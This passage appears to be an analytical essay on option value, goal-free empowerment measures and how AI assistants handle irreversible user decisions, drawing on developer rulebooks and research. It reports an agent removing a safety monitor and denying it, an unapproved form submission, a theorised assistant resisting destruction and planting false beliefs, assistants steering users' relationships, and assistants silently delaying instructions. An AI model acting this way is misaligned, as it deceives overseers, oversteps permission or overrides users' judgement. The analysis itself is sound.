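If only the owner's final situation counts as a goal, and delay doesn't matter, she again has 1 bit if she keeps the house and 0 if she sells. With a 0.3 probability of losing the buyer, keeping the house gives her log₂(1² + 0.7²), or about 0.58 bits. The assistant would no longer have an incentive to favor the switchboard, because the switches serve none of the person's goals.

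Heitzig and Potham also combine different people's power in a way that protects those with the least, and a parameter sets how strong this protection is. If the parameter is 2 and four people start with 1 bit each, no gain to three of them can make up for the fourth dropping to 0. The owner drops from 1 bit to 0 when she sells.

But an assistant that followed the formula would not always refuse to sell the house. If it did, she could not achieve the goal of selling it, and she would have no more power than if the house were already gone. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the assistant would sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible step, and then obey.

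In their example, the person gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time, and each round of asking reduces the value of success by 1%. Their formula gives 0.891 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it should ask once. Confirmation catches slips, but if the owner doesn't know whether she would miss the house, she may say "yes, sell" twice and still be wrong.

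The paper is purely theoretical. Some of the behaviour it predicts is less welcome. The assistant would probably let people pause it, but would stop them from destroying it if they relied on its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that made their goals easier to achieve.

### Bits and quasi-option value

The table compares the two measures for an owner who keeps her house in the first period.

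| Version of the house example | Empowerment | Quasi-option value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 bit | 4.8 | Wait |
| A third outcome she would never choose | 1.58 bits | 4.8 | Wait |
| She will learn nothing | 1 bit | 0 | Sell now |
| All gains and losses a tenth as large | 1 bit | 0.48 | Wait |
| 0.3 probability of losing the buyer | 0.5 bits | 3.36 | Wait |
| Early gain of 7 | 1 bit | 4.8 | Sell now |

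The third outcome might be demolishing the house, which a permit would allow. The permit raises her empowerment from log₂ 2 to log₂ 3 but adds nothing to quasi-option value, because no news would lead her to use it. An assistant that maximised empowerment might spend her money on the permit.

Even if she will learn nothing, she can still sell or stay next period, so her empowerment is unchanged. But being able to choose later does not benefit her.

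The last row shows that quasi-option value doesn't settle the decision by itself either. But it is in the same units as the early gain, so the owner can weigh it against what she would lose by waiting. Bits are not in those units. Suppose a designer gives the assistant a bonus of *c* for each bit the owner retains. An assistant that otherwise plans on averages would compare 3.2 for selling with 1.2 + *c* for keeping, and would keep the house if *c* were more than 2. That would be right for an owner who will learn how the move would turn out and wrong for one who won't. If *c* were less than 2, the assistant would sell, which would be right only for the owner who won't learn. Both owners have the same number of bits, so no single bonus can lead to the right decision for both.

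Quasi-option value and empowerment agree in one kind of case. Suppose someone could move to any of four cities and is equally likely to want each one. Living in the city she wants is worth 10, living in any other is worth 0, and she will learn which she wants before she has to choose. Keeping two cities open then has a quasi-option value of 2.5, three 5 and four 7.5. Her empowerment is 1, 1.58 and 2 bits respectively, so both measures rank the possibilities in the same order. More choice is better here because she is equally likely to want each city, each is worth the same if she wants it, and she will learn which she wants in time.

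Heitzig and Potham's measure can come closer than this. They suggest that a later version could weight each goal by the current probability that the person holds it. For the house, suppose we also weight each goal by what is at stake, and drop the logarithm and the exponent. She will want to sell with probability 0.6, and selling would then be 10 better than staying. She will want to stay with probability 0.4, and staying would then be 12 better than having sold. If she keeps the house and will know which she wants, she can attain either goal, for a total of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8. If she has sold, the total is 6, and the difference of 4.8 is the quasi-option value.

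If she will learn nothing, she will sell next period regardless of which goal would have suited her. Keeping the house is then also worth 6, and the difference disappears. So a count of attainable goals becomes quasi-option value once it includes how likely she is to want each thing, how much it matters to her and whether she will know in time. But a goal-free measure was meant to avoid the need for these facts about her.

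### When a rough measure is safer

Defenders of these measures can reply that an assistant rarely has those facts. Heitzig and Potham argue that people's goals change and nobody can reliably identify them from behaviour. A precise calculation from a wrong model of the owner may harm her more than a crude rule that keeps her options open. The result about freezing gives this reply some support, since the assistants that tried to infer a goal did much more damage to the bystander than those that did not.

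Whether the reply succeeds depends on how often each method goes wrong. Suppose an assistant serves many owners with the original numbers, and a fifth of them would learn nothing by waiting. If it always keeps the house, each of those owners loses 2, which averages 0.4 across all owners. Another assistant uses a model of each owner and picks the worse of selling and waiting with probability *e*. Each mistake costs 2.8 if the owner would have learned something and 2 if she wouldn't, so the average loss is 2.64*e* per owner. Always keeping the house is therefore better if the second assistant is wrong more than about 15% of the time. If half of the owners would learn nothing, the threshold rises to about 42%.

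The owner must also lose little by waiting. When the generous buyer's offer makes the early gain 7, every owner does best by selling now, so the crude rule is always wrong.

The designer must also count the right outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with a measure of how reliably a person could attain their goals, using 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. About 79% of pairs of states ranked in the same order on both measures. But every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so the test didn't cover the problem of irrelevant switches.

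With a real house, someone has to decide which outcomes count as different, for example that "sold" and "unsold" do but two shades of paint on the front door do not. That decision is a rough model of what the owner cares about. The best argument for the crude rule is that this model is much easier to get right than an estimate of the probability that she would miss the house.

### Should options count for more when confidence is low?

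As a compromise, Kanwal and Tran propose that the less confident an assistant is about a person's preferences, the more it should favour actions that preserve or expand that person's options. These options include the freedom to form and revise beliefs and preferences, so an assistant could narrow them by talking someone into a fixed view. They leave open how to measure any of this and have not tested the proposal.

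The rule works well when confidence is high, because an assistant that is rightly sure the owner wants to sell has no reason to protect her option to stay. It works less well when confidence is low, because it doesn't account for whether anyone will learn more. If neither the owner nor the assistant will ever find out what she wants, the assistant will never become confident, so it would keep protecting an option whose quasi-option value is zero.

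Kanwal and Tran notice a similar danger in an earlier criterion from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and selling the house fails if there is any chance the owner would regret it.

How much weight the assistant gives her options should instead depend on how much she or the assistant can expect to learn before the next decision. If the assistant is very unsure today but expects to stay that way, it should give her options almost no weight.

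## How should an assistant handle steps its user cannot undo?

An assistant can rarely estimate how much its user will learn before her next decision, so developers write general rules about irreversible steps. These rules have to cover both the steps an assistant takes itself, such as sending an acceptance, deleting a folder or paying a bill, and its advice on steps the user takes, such as selling, resigning or divorcing. She may act on that advice days later, when the assistant can no longer intervene.

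### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI added principles for agents that act in the world to its published rules, the Model Spec, on 12 September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Under the 27 October version, *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant and the user first had to agree on what the assistant could do and spend, and when it had to stop and ask. Within those limits, the assistant was to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and to prefer steps it could reverse itself. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup or do a trial run. For example, if a user asked it to delete old promotional emails, it was to offer to archive them instead.

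The Model Spec now in force dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, but regretted that OpenAI had moved the control of side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, which a user can override by saying so. The practical difference may be small, because users could already agree to particular side effects in advance. The change also fits the economics, since the options belong to the user, who may have good reason to give one up.

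The two versions deal with different kinds of uncertainty. In 2025 OpenAI told the assistant to minimise the expected irreversible costs of a misunderstanding when a user's goals were unclear. That rule addresses the assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants, and it covers only the harm from acting. In the house example, it gives the assistant a reason to hold off on selling to the generous buyer, because a mistaken sale is permanent, but it doesn't cover the loss of that buyer, which may be permanent too.

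The new version also covers users who are unsure what they will later want. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI notes that a user might on reflection regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help her think, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, but see a place for rules where errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical. They say Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life. If it disagrees with how she wants something done, it can voice its concerns but should then do it her way. It should also care about her long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Askell and colleagues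 add that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe, and that the risks of too much caution are as real as the risks of harm.

Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as these documents describe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted this again when it released the October version. Constantin also notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September.

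### Steps that nobody approved

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic withheld the details to protect the organisation, and judged that this and similar cases had minimal effect on the world. But once a form is submitted, the sender can only ask the recipient to ignore it, and the recipient may not agree.

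An agent might make this mistake because it takes a real website for part of a test. OpenAI's current root-level rules require the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise.

Constantin also mentions a case that OpenAI disclosed a week before the new Model Spec came out, in which an agent took out a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. Someone can usually reinstall a monitor, so the step was probably reversible, but people can reverse only the steps they know about. If an assistant deletes a folder and says nothing, a backup kept for 30 days may expire before the user notices the folder is missing. An honest record of what the assistant has done therefore protects the user's options as much as choosing actions cautiously does.

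### How often should it ask for confirmation?

The argument for asking users to confirm a step they cannot undo is that answering takes seconds, while a mistake may last for years. It is strongest when the assistant may have misunderstood, because the user can then correct it immediately. But each question makes the next one less effective. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

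Careful users would also approve most sensible steps, so the 93% approval rate doesn't show that the questions are useless. Their value depends on how much harm the other 7% of answers prevent. If a user could undo an unwanted file change in a minute, asking saves her about four seconds on average, roughly the time it takes to read the question. If 7% of instructions to sell a house were slips, and each would cost the owner $100,000, asking would save her $7,000 on average.

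Unnecessary questions can also let serious mistakes through. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps in a day, one of which is an irreversible mistake, and its user reads ten requests carefully and approves the rest unread. If the agent asks about every step, she has a 10% chance of catching the mistake. If it asks only about the ten steps that seem hardest to undo, she will catch the mistake whenever it is among them. Asking less is therefore safer if those ten steps include the mistake more than 10% of the time.

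Claude Code's "auto mode" follows this approach, using classifiers (models that sort actions into types) to reduce the number of requests. OpenAI similarly warned in 2025 that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything. It proposed settling more in a single question. In one of its examples, a user wants the assistant to book a business trip to London. The assistant lists the flights, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, asks once whether this is right, and then makes all the reservations.

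The owner's assistant could likewise agree with her early on that it will answer enquiries and arrange viewings without asking, but will not accept an offer until she has seen the final terms.

### Does expected-value reasoning undervalue flexibility?

Some writers think no such arrangement is enough, because the design of AI systems makes them unsuited to irreversible decisions. Li (2026) makes this argument in *Metis AI*, using the economics of option value. *Metis* is Greek for practical knowledge that depends on context. The paper concerns tasks that people do entirely on computers but that AI cannot reliably take over, such as planning treatment for a cancer patient whose family disagrees about it. Li lists five features that make such tasks hard to automate, and the first is that their consequences cannot be undone.

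Li cites Arrow and Fisher for the claim that keeping the ability to act differently later has a positive quasi-option value. Li argues that standard expected-value optimisation systematically underweights this value because it treats the decision as a one-shot calculation, and so commits too early. Li also takes Dixit and Pindyck to show that irreversible action is rational only above a much higher threshold, and sees an "architectural contradiction" in systems that maximise expected utility.

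In the house example, an assistant that leaves out the later choice compares 3.2 with 0 and sells, while one that includes it compares 3.2 with 6 and waits. Both maximise expected value, and the second needs no extra allowance for flexibility.

The decision-maker in Arrow and Fisher's model maximises expected benefits, and in real-options theory so does the firm that waits to invest. Arrow, Fisher and Henry criticised planners for ignoring what they might learn later, not for using expected value.

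Li also argues that optimisation fails when the loss from an error is unbounded. But if an action carried any chance of an infinite loss, its expected value would be infinitely bad, so a system that maximised expected value would refuse to act. That might be a serious fault, but it is the opposite of committing too early.

A weaker version of the claim is true. Designers often leave out later choices, as in methods that let an assistant only ask or act. They can also score an assistant over too short a period. If the score for the owner's assistant covers only the first period, selling is worth 2 and keeping is worth 0, so the assistant will learn to sell. A more capable model would learn this faster. The solution is to score the whole plan.

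An assistant can also consider every plan and still misjudge how much the owner will learn. That mistake does not always favour the irreversible step of selling, because it can instead make the assistant wait when it should sell.

Another part of Li's paper weakens the appeal to Arrow and Fisher. Li distinguishes uncertainty, where people lack information, from equivocality, where they interpret the same information differently, and holds that more data cannot resolve the second. The cancer patient's family may be in that position. If nothing they could learn would change the decision, the quasi-option value of waiting is zero, and the tumour may grow in the meantime. If another day of discussion could change their minds, waiting has some value, but that value comes from the discussion and not from another scan.

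Li's better reason for keeping a person in charge is that law and professional practice often require a named human to answer for a decision. A doctor who signs a treatment plan accepts responsibility for it in a way that software does not. This supports having the owner accept the buyer's offer herself, even if her assistant could perfectly calculate the value of waiting.

### Advising on a life choice

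An assistant that only gives advice cannot stop its user from taking an irreversible step. She can resign or end a marriage without telling it, so it can only influence what she believes and wants before she acts. *Who's in Charge?* examined this influence in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

The study counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. In its example, which is close to the one that started the economics of option value, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade them that the forest is only scrubland, press them into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their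 view. They keep all their options in each case, so a count of options, like the empowerment measures, would miss the harm.

The researchers could rarely observe what users went on to do, so they looked for conversations with the potential for each kind of distortion. The most common severe potential was for distorted beliefs, found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or under 1,500 in the sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Problems were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, where people also discuss many of their least reversible choices.

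In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without helping them work out what they valued. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, chose the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying. Users appeared to send these messages almost unchanged, and the study reports that some later regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

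Users nonetheless gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment a thumbs-up more often than average, which is a warning for developers who train models on such ratings. The researchers also tested a model that scores answers for use in training. It sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score, although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. People typically rate an answer before they have experienced its consequences, so a rating can't reflect later regret. But the people who leave ratings may differ from other users. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to someone else, and do not regard deference as harmful in itself.

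In the ratings data, moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why. The mix of people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

Distorted judgement also reduces what an open option is worth. Suppose that by the next period the owner only repeats what her assistant has told her, and the assistant has no information beyond today's odds. Waiting is then worth at most 1.2 instead of 6, and she would have done better to sell for 3.2. If an assistant advises her to wait and then makes up her mind for her, she gives up the early gain for nothing.

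Advice to wait can therefore harm her as much as advice to act, and she is less likely to blame anyone for it. The assistant can help more by telling her what a sale would rule out, when the buyer's offer expires and what she could find out before then. If she asks for its opinion, it can give one and say which facts would change it.

### Keeping someone else's options open

The authority in Arrow and Fisher's model receives both the benefits and the losses from its caution. An assistant that delays a sale loses nothing. Its developer may even gain, because an owner whose sale goes badly may complain or sue, while an owner talked out of a good sale may never know what she lost.

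Suppose the developer counts the owner's losses in full but only a fraction *f* of her gains. With the generous buyer, selling now gains the owner 17 with probability 0.6 and loses her 5 with probability 0.4, so the developer values selling at 10.2*f* − 2 and waiting at 6*f*. If *f* is below about 0.48, the developer will prefer an assistant that waits, although selling now would leave the owner better off by 2.2 on average. Askell and colleagues recognise this danger, worrying that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

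A developer may also profit if users keep coming back, and someone who is still deciding has more to discuss than someone who has signed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that the company intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit the user. Few developers would knowingly cost a customer $22,000 to keep her subscription for a few more months, but if they trained a model to prolong conversations, its score would not include her loss. A fee for each completed sale would create the opposite bias, towards selling now, because an immediate sale is certain to earn the fee, while an owner who waits has only a 60% chance of selling.

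Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes an agent's owner, who runs it, from its *principal*, the person on whose behalf it acts. The owner can shut the agent down, but its authority to act comes from the principal, who can withdraw that authority. Ferreira also wants agents to record what they deliberately did not do. This matters because inaction is easy to overlook. Suppose the woman tells her assistant to accept the offer tonight, and it holds the message until morning without telling her, in case she changes her mind. If she was right that the move would suit her, and there is a 5% chance that the buyer leaves overnight, the delay costs her 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, or $6,000, on average. Asking "Shall I send this now? You won't be able to withdraw" would protect her from a slip and take her almost no effort.

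OpenAI's 2025 rules did not let an assistant go beyond the agreed limits, even if doing so seemed to be in the user's best interest. The same reasoning should apply when an assistant holds back from a step it was told to take. It may object, and it has more reason to do so when the step is permanent and the instruction looks hasty. Once the user has heard the objection and repeated the instruction, further delay only replaces the user's judgement with the assistant's, unless the step would seriously harm someone else.

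She may also want the step because it is irreversible. The right to withdraw from the sale within a few days was worth up to $6,400 to her, so she should give the buyer a binding acceptance if he will add more than that to his offer in return. A person who deletes old letters may want to be sure that nobody will ever read them, and someone who closes a gambling account may want to make it hard to return. Archiving the letters or suspending the account would defeat the purpose. An assistant can reasonably offer the reversible version once, but it should not substitute that version without asking.

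An assistant is poorly placed to hold a user to an earlier commitment. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person, and Mowshowitz found this order of authority essentially unchanged in the current version. If a gambler tells the assistant on Monday never to reopen an account and on Friday to reopen it, the assistant will normally follow Friday's instruction. But on Monday it can close the account in a way that nobody can reverse later.
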